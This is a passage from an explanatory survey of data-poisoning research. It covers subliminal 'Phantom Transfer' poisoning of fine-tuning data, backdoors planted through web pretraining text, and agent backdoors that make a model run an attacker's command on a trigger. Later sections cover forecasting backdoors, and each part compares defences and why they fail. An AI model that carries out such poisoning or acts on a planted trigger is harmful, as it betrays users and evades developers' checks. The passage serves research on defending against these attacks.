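The average on the same data was 51 per cent with no defence and 56 per cent with random removal. Random removal is unlikely to strengthen an attack, so the five-point difference gives an idea of how much these averages vary by chance. The word counts and the basic reviewer had no clear effect.

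The attack succeeded less often after paraphrasing than after random removal in 15 of the 16 pairings, and its success rate was about a third lower on average, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. For Reagan and GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate fell from 78 to 24 per cent. The exception was the United Kingdom with the same model, where it rose from 36 to 52 per cent. The informed reviewer also did better than random removal in 14 of the 16 pairings, but by only eight points on average. A success rate of 36 per cent after paraphrasing is still far above the 0.25 per cent of a clean model, so a defender can't trust the paraphrased data.

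*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found paraphrasing unreliable, in tests of ordinary subliminal learning on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A training method that limits how far the model moves from its starting point, especially early in training, reduced the unwanted traits more consistently.

### How far the result extends

Every sample in the main datasets was poisoned, as could happen if a defender bought or downloaded a whole dataset from an attacker, or generated one with a compromised model. The datasets don't represent attacks in which a contributor slips some samples into a large shared collection.

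The difference matters because success depended on the poisoned share. In smaller experiments, 2,000 poisons among 5,000 samples worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker who controls only a small share of the data should therefore achieve much less. For some backdoors in pretraining text, by contrast, a roughly constant number of documents, about 250, was enough. Draganov and colleagues note that mixing in clean data can weaken the attack, but the defender needs enough data known to be clean. They also built a backdoor version, in which the preference appears mainly when the prompt refers to a certain subject. It still worked after screening by the informed reviewer and after paraphrasing, but the lowest poisoned share in these experiments was one half.

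A wholly poisoned dataset is also an unfair test for feature-space filters. Draganov and colleagues tried activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and one other outlier detector on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the attack still succeeded between 30 and 82 per cent of the time. If every sample is poisoned, removing outliers leaves only poisoned samples, however good the method is. A defender can't infer from these results how the filters would perform on a mixed dataset.

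Another of their tests suggests that single samples do carry a faint signal. They trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell apart clean samples and the poisons for each of the four subjects. It was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When they used it as a filter, the attack failed completely for Stalin but still succeeded between 34 and 56 per cent of the time for the other three. A real defender wouldn't have labelled poisons for the targeted subject to train on.

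The attack changed a sentiment, and the main test was whether a model names something as its favourite. This is quite different from making a model approve a particular loan or give a wrong medical answer. The attack also didn't work for every subject. With 30 public figures as targets, the largest Gemma-3 model became at least 10 percentage points more likely to name 11 of them, but no more likely to name seven others. In another test, the method made a small Llama model claim superior intelligence in all its answers, compared with 10 per cent after clean training.

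Lower scores on general tests may also have made the attack easier to notice than the filter results alone would indicate. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam, GPT-4.1 scored 70 per cent after clean fine-tuning and between 50 and 64 per cent after poisoned fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56 per cent after clean fine-tuning and between 23 and 36 per cent after poisoned fine-tuning. These are single runs, and the gap was smaller in a second group of poisoned datasets. But a drop of 20 points or more would worry most developers, even if they couldn't tell from it what was wrong.

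Draganov and colleagues didn't test human reviewers. They thought the samples looked harmless, but someone who read several hundred in a row might notice a common tone or a preference for certain words. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the plain version of the attack but were much less reliable for the backdoor version.

### Why GradSentry's success doesn't contradict this

GradSentry found every poison, while filters given a full description of Phantom Transfer found almost none of its poison. These results can both be right because the model learns from the two kinds of poison in different ways.

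Each poisoned sample in GradSentry's tests contained the complete backdoor, with both a trigger in the prompt and a strange addition to the response. The model is unlikely to predict that addition, so learning it requires an unusual change to the parameters, which shows in the sample's gradient. These backdoors also resemble the standard one that Draganov and colleagues' word count and reviewing model caught completely, so they are probably among the easier poisons to detect.

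A Phantom Transfer sample contains no such lesson, because "Madrid" is the right answer and a clean model would give it too. The model instead learns from small tendencies shared by thousands of responses. This fits the theory behind TraceGuard, in which an attack spread over many patterns needs only a faint trace in each.

A tendency too weak to detect in one sample can be obvious across a whole dataset. Suppose a certain word appears in 1 per cent of clean responses and 1.2 per cent of poisoned ones. If half of all samples are poisoned, a sample containing the word has a 55 per cent chance of being poisoned, barely better than chance. But in 52,000 responses, the word should appear about 520 times if the data is clean and 624 times if it is poisoned. The standard deviation of the clean count is only about 23, so a defender who knew the normal rate would notice the excess.

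GradSentry would probably do badly on Phantom Transfer, though neither study tested this. The poisoned responses are short and unsurprising, so their gradients should look like those of clean samples. If the whole dataset were poisoned, GradSentry would also have no clean scores to separate from the poisoned ones.

### Checking the dataset as a whole

*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) turns the responses into feature vectors, combines them over the whole dataset, and compares the result with what a clean model writes for the same prompts. It then looks for the words whose vectors best match the difference. When a clean version of the teacher was available, a word related to the hidden subject was among the 20 best candidates in almost every case. When the teacher was unknown, the method did less well but still much better than chance.

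The candidates often name a broad category rather than the exact subject, and the method can't distinguish praise from criticism. Every example in its datasets was also poisoned, and each dataset had one hidden subject. A defender would still learn that something had pushed thousands of unrelated answers towards a category such as religion, which is a good reason to reject the data.

Hu and colleagues look for the hidden instruction directly. If a teacher wrote the responses while following an instruction s, then no other instruction should explain those responses better. The defender can therefore keep the model fixed and search for

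    s = argmin over s of   average of −log p(response | prompt, s)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the response when it has the instruction s. Trying every possible text is hopeless, so their method, SALVE, begins with 128 adjustable vectors in place of an instruction and optimises those. It then asks the same model to put the vectors into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that best explain a batch of samples.

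Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences generated by teacher models that preferred a cat, dog, eagle or owl. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, a similar earlier method, did so in 17, but seven methods that didn't have the model put the vectors into words never did. SALVE also recovered traits from datasets on which a student model had trained without acquiring them. A positive result therefore shows that the data carries a trait, but not that a particular model will acquire it. The mathematical argument assumes that the trait came from an instruction and that nobody filtered the responses afterwards, although SALVE also worked on filtered data.

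Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the changes that training makes. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The defender fine-tunes the same base model on each one separately and records how far the parameters move. A hidden trait should move them by about the same amount every time, while the skills for each task vary. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction with a large average and a small variance:

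    û  ∝  S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary between datasets. For example, suppose four datasets move the parameters by (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 10) and (1.1, 10), where the first number is the change in the trait and the second is the change in a skill. The average, (1, 6), points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16, and dividing the average by them gives (100, 0.375), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

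To find out what the trait is, the defender pushes the model much further in that direction and reads its output. In the experiments, the model began to mention the preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher had no hidden trait. A person therefore has to judge whether the exaggerated model shows a trait or just a skill that all the datasets taught equally.

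## Screening pretraining text collected from the web

Pretraining text, from which a language model first learns to write, can run to hundreds of billions of tokens, most of them copied from public websites. A patient person could read a fine-tuning set of 5,000 samples, but not this much text. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, which they built to remove bad writing rather than attacks. The risk depends on how much poisoned text passes the filters and how much is needed to train the model to do what the attacker wants.

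### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies of them. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. It supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed text through the filters for that corpus, whose steps are typical:

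1. Extraction keeps the readable text of a page and drops menus, buttons and layout code.
2. Rule-based filters remove pages that come from blocked addresses, have an unsuitable length, contain too many symbols or repeat themselves.
3. A language filter keeps pages that a small classifier rates as more than 65 per cent likely to be English and that contain at least two very common English words.
4. A quality classifier scores each remaining page, and the page stays if its score passes a threshold for its topic.
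5. Deduplication removes repeated documents.

Developers usually train quality classifiers on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. No screening step checks whether a statement is true or why somebody wrote it. Graf and colleagues tested a page to which they had added a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page passed with a quality score about 300 times the threshold.

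The filters also evaluate whole pages. The texts Graf and colleagues added averaged 37.5 words, so the result depended mostly on the rest of the page. Whole-document deduplication has the same weakness, because two different pages remain different even if they contain the same comment. In these tests, deduplication removed nothing that the other filters had left.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the chance that text from an outsider, such as a reader's comment on somebody else's website, ends up in a training corpus. In July 2026 they put the three parts of that chance at

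    P(included)  =  P(page takes outside text) × P(text captured) × P(page survives the filters)

                 =  0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055  ≈  0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent. The table applies the same figures to a million crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries outside text | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps that text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
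| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |
| Deduplication | 100% | 1,340 |

To get these figures, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced those comments with short questions and answers in their own copies of the pages, without posting anything on real websites, then ran a public extraction tool and the Dolma 3 filters. Production crawlers and other developers' filters may give different results.

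The first factor is probably too high, because a page that shows comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate, larger count, Graf and colleagues found comment forms that required no account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent. Using that share would lower the estimate from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent. Spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page would lower it further.

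But the first factor offers little protection against an attacker who can recognise pages that accept outside text. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random, but only about 6,300 if they limited themselves to pages that accept outside text.

The filters barely distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones. They remove 94.5 per cent of the pages with captured poison (the true positive rate), but also 92.8 per cent of the same kind of pages when the comments are genuine (the false positive rate). Filtering therefore makes the corpus much smaller but does little to reduce the proportion of poisoned pages.

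To test an adaptive attacker, Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the added text over several rounds, using the filters' verdicts as feedback. Survival did not rise significantly, because it depended more on the surrounding page than on the wording of the added text.

Extraction can completely block some kinds of outside text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements, because they load only after the crawler has saved the page.

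### Why false claims survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, each in more than 250 documents that had already passed the filters. They asked a model to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained of the poison.

| Poison | Documents in which it survived |
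|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answer after a trigger | 6.7% (trigger), 70.0% (answer) |
| False claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |

As with fine-tuning data, paraphrasing keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so it removes most gibberish and odd triggers but usually leaves false claims written in fluent English. In the third row, the unsafe answers mostly survived, but the triggers meant to activate them did not. Paraphrasing may therefore help against backdoors with unusual triggers, but it can't replace fact-checking.

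### Checking for changes instead of quality

A defender who has a trusted earlier copy of the content can check whether it has changed, without judging its quality or intent. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied collections where this check is possible.

Curators often publish large sets of captioned images as lists of web addresses, so the image at an address may change before a user downloads it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two such datasets for $60. They tested a targeted attack on a private copy of one of them, LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the set, made the trained model put a chosen picture in the class the attacker wanted 60 per cent of the time.

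Curators can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Six datasets adopted such hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. The check also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes.

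Wikipedia needs a different defence because it regularly publishes a full copy of itself, and a malicious edit can remain in that copy for good even if moderators undo it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles if nobody blocked the attacker's accounts, an assumption they think unlikely. Holding each copy back for review would help because moderators undo, by their estimate, about 50 per cent of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day.

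Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

Neither defence works for Common Crawl as a whole, because it has no trusted original and no moderators, and a legitimate page may change completely between visits. Graf and colleagues suggest some partial measures but did not test them. Developers could remove comments during extraction or filter them separately, and could flag pages where new outside text appears between two crawls. If they keep records of where each document came from, they could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous text.

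### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the amount of poison in pretraining data as a percentage, which makes large models look safer. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could hope to supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

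The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, for 72 models in all.

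The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a simple behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

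They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the poison taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model:

    success rate  =  0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),   where n is the number of samples and β the number of poisons

According to this formula, an attack needs about 17 poisoned samples among 1,000 to reach a success rate of 50 per cent, and about 20 among 100,000. The number of poisoned samples hardly changes, but their share of the total falls from 1.7 to 0.02 per cent. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data about as well.

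If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus, a developer can't dilute the poison by adding clean text, and detection becomes very hard. Suppose the documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens average 1,000 tokens each. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 2.6 million clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Still, a detector that removed 90 per cent of the poison would raise the number of documents the attacker has to supply from 250 to about 2,500, which could matter if each one is hard to place.

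The figure of 250 documents is for teaching a model to produce gibberish, one of the easiest behaviours to teach. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says in its summary that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that getting documents into the training data at all was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number needed. HALFLIFE addresses that obstacle, but the two results can't be combined directly, because Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were partly gibberish, whereas Graf and colleagues measured the survival of short, fluent comments.

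Souly and colleagues also didn't put their models through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They simulated part of it for a related backdoor that made models switch from English to German. Further training on samples that taught the opposite behaviour cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 and to almost zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write samples that contradict it.

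### Where a count is not enough

Other experiments show that the number of poisons doesn't determine success by itself. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with poisons meant to make a model answer in German under certain conditions. With 100,000 clean samples, 500 poisons worked and 400 did not, though this minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, which was 128. With 500 poisons, adding clean samples weakened the attack once the average batch held less than one poison. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent even with 400,000 clean samples. So dilution can help a defender when the attacker has barely enough poison, but do little when the attacker has three times as much.

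Some effects, including Phantom Transfer and general damage to a model, depend more on the percentage of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured perplexity on clean text. The increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, and that power changed with model size and training length.

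Unlike general damage, a backdoor depends on a trigger that clean text rarely contains, so clean text does little to train the model to ignore it. This may be why adding clean text weakens a backdoor so little. A defender should record both measures and the number of tokens, since a "document" can be a sentence or a book.

### A backdoor that survives later training

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning only the pretraining text could make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents in three stages: imitating good answers,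 learning from comparisons between answers, and practising command-line tasks that a program could check.

The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and tried each request 32 times. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7 per cent of the requests, which matters if an attacker can wait for one success among many uses. On a single try, it did so 50.9 per cent of the time, which indicates the risk each time the trigger appears.

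This trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request. A second trigger, which the attacker would have to insert, worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests in 32 tries and 1.8 per cent on a single try. If every request had had a 1.8 per cent chance on each try, about 44 per cent would have succeeded at least once. The successes must therefore have clustered on a small group of requests, which a test with only a few requests could easily miss.

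Normal testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. After all three later stages, the poisoned models got the first token of the right command 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the clean agent. On versions of the requests without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

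These experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues' 250. When Hu, Hu and colleagues used 250, the attack failed in all five runs. Their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so this was not quite a fair test of the earlier finding. But 2,500 of them contain slightly more tokens than Souly and colleagues' 250, and with that number the best result was 1.4 per cent in 32 tries. A backdoor that must control an action and survive later training seems to need much more poison than one that produces gibberish straight after pretraining.

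Each of these smaller tests is a single run, so the results are noisy. Three runs at the largest size, with the inserted trigger and the full amount of poison, gave results from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent. In the smaller tests, 50,000 documents gave 20.8 per cent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on two and a half times as much text.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

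In the agent study, the attack's success rose steeply with model size. But when Graf and colleagues trained models on poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, later training on clean conversations removed more of the effect from larger models. The table compares the two studies at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Study and measure | Parameters | Before later training | After later training |
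|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues: shift towards the favoured company, in percentage points | 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| | 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| | 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| Hu, Hu and colleagues: at least one success in 32 tries, in per cent | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 51.9 |
| | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.7 |

In the agent study, the single-try rate also rose with model size, from 0.7 to 10.9 to 50.9 per cent, so the study's generous measure doesn't explain the disagreement. The amount of poison doesn't explain it either. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so at the same percentage of poison, their largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest, yet it kept less of the effect.

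The planted behaviours are a more likely explanation. A preference for one company has no trigger, so it can influence any answer on the subject, and training on thousands of clean conversations may change how the model answers such questions in general. The agent's behaviour appears only with the trigger, which the clean data never pairs with a correct response. Later training helped this backdoor to appear, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format of agent requests. A developer who tested the 1.7-billion-parameter model before that stage would have seen the backdoor work on only 2.9 per cent of requests.

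The way the poison was written also made a large difference. Hu, Hu and colleagues' version in ordinary prose of many styles reached 92.7 per cent, while a second version made up of sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of requests at the largest size. Graf and colleagues' poison was closer to the weaker version, since it consisted of 40 short questions and answers for each pair of companies, which the models saw repeatedly.

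The agent study also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because all three models trained on the same text. The smallest got about 170 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Small models that train for that long might lose rare associations they would otherwise keep. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, but the effects that remained in their larger models after later training were so small that chance may account for some of the differences. At 709 million parameters, for example, the remaining shift was 0.9 points with 0.1 per cent poison and 2.7 points with 0.01 per cent.

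Training the same range of models on both kinds of poison, with the same later training, would show how much of the disagreement comes from model size. Until someone does this, developers have no good reason to expect a larger model or more clean training to remove a backdoor that the filters miss.

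## Models that forecast and models that keep learning

A forecasting model takes recent values of a series, such as the number of cars passing a sensor, and predicts the next ones. Cities use such forecasts to time traffic lights, and power companies use them to plan supply.

Poison in forecasting data is hard to see because each label is a list of numbers rather than a class, so no label is obviously wrong. The training set is usually one long record, which a program cuts into overlapping windows. Each window pairs a stretch of past values with the values that followed, which serve as the label. Anyone who can edit the record can therefore change inputs and labels together.

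### A backdoor in a forecast

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, planted a backdoor in models that forecast many related series at once. The attacker picks some moments in the record and some of the sensors. Around each moment t, the attacker overwrites eleven readings:

    4 readings before t    =  last untouched reading + trigger
    7 readings from t on   =  last untouched reading + target pattern

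Suppose a sensor counts cars. The trigger is (+3, −4, +5, −4), and the target pattern is a false traffic peak, (+10, +20, +30, +40, +30, +20, +10).

| Series | Last untouched reading | Next four | Following seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training record, original | 200 | 201, 199, 200, 202 | 198, 201, 200, 199, 202, 200, 201 |
| Training record, poisoned | 200 | 203, 196, 205, 196 | 210, 220, 230, 240, 230, 220, 210 |
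| Live readings with the trigger | 150 | 153, 146, 155, 146 | not yet known |
| Poisoned model's forecast | – | – | 158, 171, 179, 186, 183, 168, 161 |

The attacker wants the live forecast to be 160, 170, 180, 190, 180, 170, 160. The model's forecast differs from these values by 2 cars on average. If traffic actually stays at 150, the forecast is wrong by about 22 cars on average. As with image backdoors, the attacker also has to alter the live input, in this case by tampering with four readings.

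In the actual attack, a small network generates a new trigger each time from the readings just before it, because the attacker can't wait to see later readings. To make the trigger look like ordinary noise, the attack limits its size and uses a penalty to make its ups and downs roughly cancel. The attacker trains this generator against a substitute forecasting model, updating each in turn.

Lin and colleagues also looked at which moments are easiest to poison. They sorted the moments in the record into ten groups by how badly a clean model forecast them, and found that the backdoor worked best in the group with the worst forecasts. They therefore place the poison at moments like these.

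They measured success by mean absolute error, the average gap between the forecast and a reference. The reference is what really happened for clean inputs and the attacker's pattern for inputs with the trigger, so a low error on triggered inputs means the attack worked. The table gives averages over three forecasting models. The first three datasets contain traffic data, and ETTm1 contains data from electricity transformers.

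| Dataset | Error on clean inputs, clean model | Error on clean inputs, poisoned model | Gap from attacker's pattern, clean model | Gap from attacker's pattern, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

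On PEMS03, the poisoned models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they forecast ordinary traffic, and their error on clean inputs rose by less than 6 per cent. On the weather data, error on clean inputs fell by a third. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused that drop, so small differences in this table may mean little. A simple random trigger also reduced the gap between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern on PEMS03 to 21.99, so most of the effect there didn't depend on the trigger generator.

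The attack used 3 per cent of moments and 30 per cent of the series. Each moment involves eleven readings, so if the altered stretches don't overlap, they cover a third of the record for the chosen series, or about a tenth of all values.

Two anomaly detectors still found little, even though Lin and colleagues had trained them on clean data. Their AUC (area under the ROC curve) scores were between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned moment above a random clean one.

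### Separating the trigger from its effect

In BackTime, the false pattern begins immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every affected series, so an investigator who found one strange forecast would know where to look for the cause. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, TDBA, that removes this clue by giving each series its own delay. A trigger at six o'clock could produce a false peak on one road soon afterwards and on another road later.

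The trigger has to encode the delay before the false pattern starts. For each series, the attacker gives the trigger generator a smooth bump centred on the step where the pattern should start. Training rewards the generator for producing the pattern there and penalises it for disturbing the rest of the forecast. In a test on one forecasting model, removing the bump raised the error at the attacked positions by 81 to 94 per cent.

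The next table gives averages over three forecasting models for the version of TDBA that uses BackTime's kind of generator.

| Dataset | Gap from pattern, BackTime | Gap from pattern, TDBA | Error elsewhere in the forecast, BackTime | Error elsewhere in the forecast, TDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 22.04 | 17.21 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| PEMS04 | 30.75 | 27.85 | 22.96 | 21.88 |
| PEMS08 | 25.10 | 17.52 | 19.58 | 18.46 |
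| Weather | 23.22 | 3.68 | 11.39 | 11.59 |
| ETTh1 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.00 | 2.28 |

TDBA did better than BackTime on four of the five datasets, although BackTime was not designed for varying delays. A second version, which works backwards from the false future to a suitable trigger, also beat BackTime on ETTh1. The delays were short because a seven-step pattern can start at only six positions in a twelve-step forecast. An anomaly detector scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on the poisoned traffic data.

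*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended forecasting backdoors from 12 steps to 720. But its attacker also controls the training procedure, so the results don't show what poisoned data alone can do.

### TimeGuard

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 existing backdoor defences to forecasting and found that most of them barely helped. With spectral signatures, for example, the gap between the forecast and BackTime's pattern on PEMS03 only rose from 14.2 to 15.2. (For a defender, a larger gap is better.)

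One reason is that most filters judge a whole window at a time. If the attacker has changed 30 per cent of the series, the other 70 per cent dominate the window's score. Another is that the loss on poisoned windows soon falls to the level of clean ones, which leaves little for filters based on training loss to detect. The overlap between windows also makes poisoned and clean windows harder to tell apart. With 12 steps of input and 12 of output, one altered stretch of eleven readings appears in 34 windows. Only seven of these have the whole trigger in the input and at least part of the pattern in the output, and only one of the seven has the whole pattern in the output.

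TimeGuard judges each series separately, so it can discard one sensor's readings in a window and keep the rest. It trains on a pool of readings that seem reliable, which it builds as follows:

1. Train a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker designed the link between trigger and pattern to work forwards, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. Keep the 20 per cent with the lowest loss.
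2. Measure how different each window is from its nearest neighbours, and keep the 20 per cent that differ most:

        S(x) = (1/K) Σ [1 − r(x, xⱼ)],   summed over the K nearest neighbours xⱼ of x

3. Train the forecasting model for ten passes on the windows that met both conditions.
4. Enlarge the pool gradually to half of the data, each time choosing the windows with the lowest loss from among those with a high S.

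Here r is a correlation that gives most weight to the readings around the boundary between past and future. It equals 1 when two windows rise and fall together. TimeGuard assumes that poisoned windows resemble one another. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues support this assumption with a proof for a simplified forecasting model, in which the upper limit on the attacker's error shrinks as the poisoned inputs become more alike. The proof shows that similarity among poisons helps an attack, but it doesn't rule out a successful attack with dissimilar ones.

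The table compares TimeGuard with PDB, the best earlier defence, which needs some data known to be clean. All figures are averages over three forecasting models.

| Dataset and attack | Error on clean inputs, no defence | Error on clean inputs, TimeGuard | Gap from pattern, no defence | Gap from pattern, PDB | Gap from pattern, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, random trigger | 17.63 | 17.93 | 17.77 | 54.69 | 104.68 |
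| PEMS03, BackTime | 17.61 | 18.05 | 14.20 | 22.40 | 39.30 |
| Weather, BackTime | 10.77 | 10.72 | 15.91 | 56.44 | 66.53 |
| ETTm1, BackTime | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard clearly disrupts the backdoor on the first two datasets. On ETTm1, it barely outperforms PDB against BackTime, and error on clean inputs rises by 14 per cent. TimeGuard depends heavily on checking each series separately. When it checked whole windows instead, the gap for BackTime on PEMS03 dropped from 39.30 to 14.93, almost the same as with no defence.

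A large gap shows that the forecast didn't follow the attacker's pattern, but the forecast may still be wrong. In the car example, a correct forecast of 150 would be about 23 away from the attacker's pattern, so a forecast 100 away from the pattern would be wrong by at least 77. The gap of 104.68 in the table may therefore mean that the trigger still disturbs the forecast, though no longer in the way the attacker planned.

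Nguyen, Liang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who made the poisoned windows easier to reconstruct backwards and less like one another. Without a defence, this attack was slightly weaker than BackTime, with a gap of 15.34. TimeGuard raised the gap to 30.58, so the attacker regained some, but not all, of the effect that TimeGuard had removed. Training with TimeGuard took about 1.6 times as long as ordinary training.

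### Poison that stays within the normal scatter

Forecasting is a form of regression, which means predicting a number. In other regression tasks, such as estimating a house price from its size and location, an attacker can also exploit the way clean data scatter around the right answer. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, using four datasets, including loans and house prices. Their attack is indiscriminate, not targeted. They also split the data at random, so they didn't test forecasts over time.

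Their attacker balances damage against the risk of detection:

    choose P to maximise   α L(ŵ; validation data) − (1 − α) R(P)

    where   R(P) = L(P; clean model + σ) × L(P; clean model − σ)

L is the squared error, σ is the typical distance of clean points from the clean model's predictions, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to damage. The attacker first rescales both terms so that neither dominates. R is zero when all the poisons lie exactly σ above the clean model's predictions, or all exactly σ below. At that distance they look like ordinary scatter but still pull the model to one side.

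Suppose the clean model values a type of house at $200,000 and σ is $20,000. If 2 per cent of the sales in the training data are poisons priced at $400,000, the average rises by $4,000, but the poisons are easy to spot. If 20 per cent are poisons priced at $220,000, the average rises by the same amount, but each poison looks normal. A stealthy attacker therefore needs many more poisons. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider poisoning on that scale realistic when the data come from cheap sensors that share a security flaw.

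Against the stealthiest attacks (α = 0.1), most of the existing defences tested made the model worse than no defence did. One, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors and drops the rest. When the poisons lie closer to the regression line than many genuine points do, TRIM drops genuine points, and the poisons' share of the remaining data grows.

The defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, BayesClean, uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values around each prediction:

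    variance of the prediction at x  =  estimated noise + uncertainty about the model's parameters at x

BayesClean rejects points that lie more than a fixed number of standard deviations from the prediction. Poisons that disagree with the clean data raise the estimated noise, so the accepted range widens and BayesClean rejects fewer genuine points. The defender doesn't have to supply trusted data or, as with TRIM, guess how many poisons there are. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisons when they made up about 24 per cent of the data, even with their exact number given. BayesClean still filtered them out at 30 per cent.

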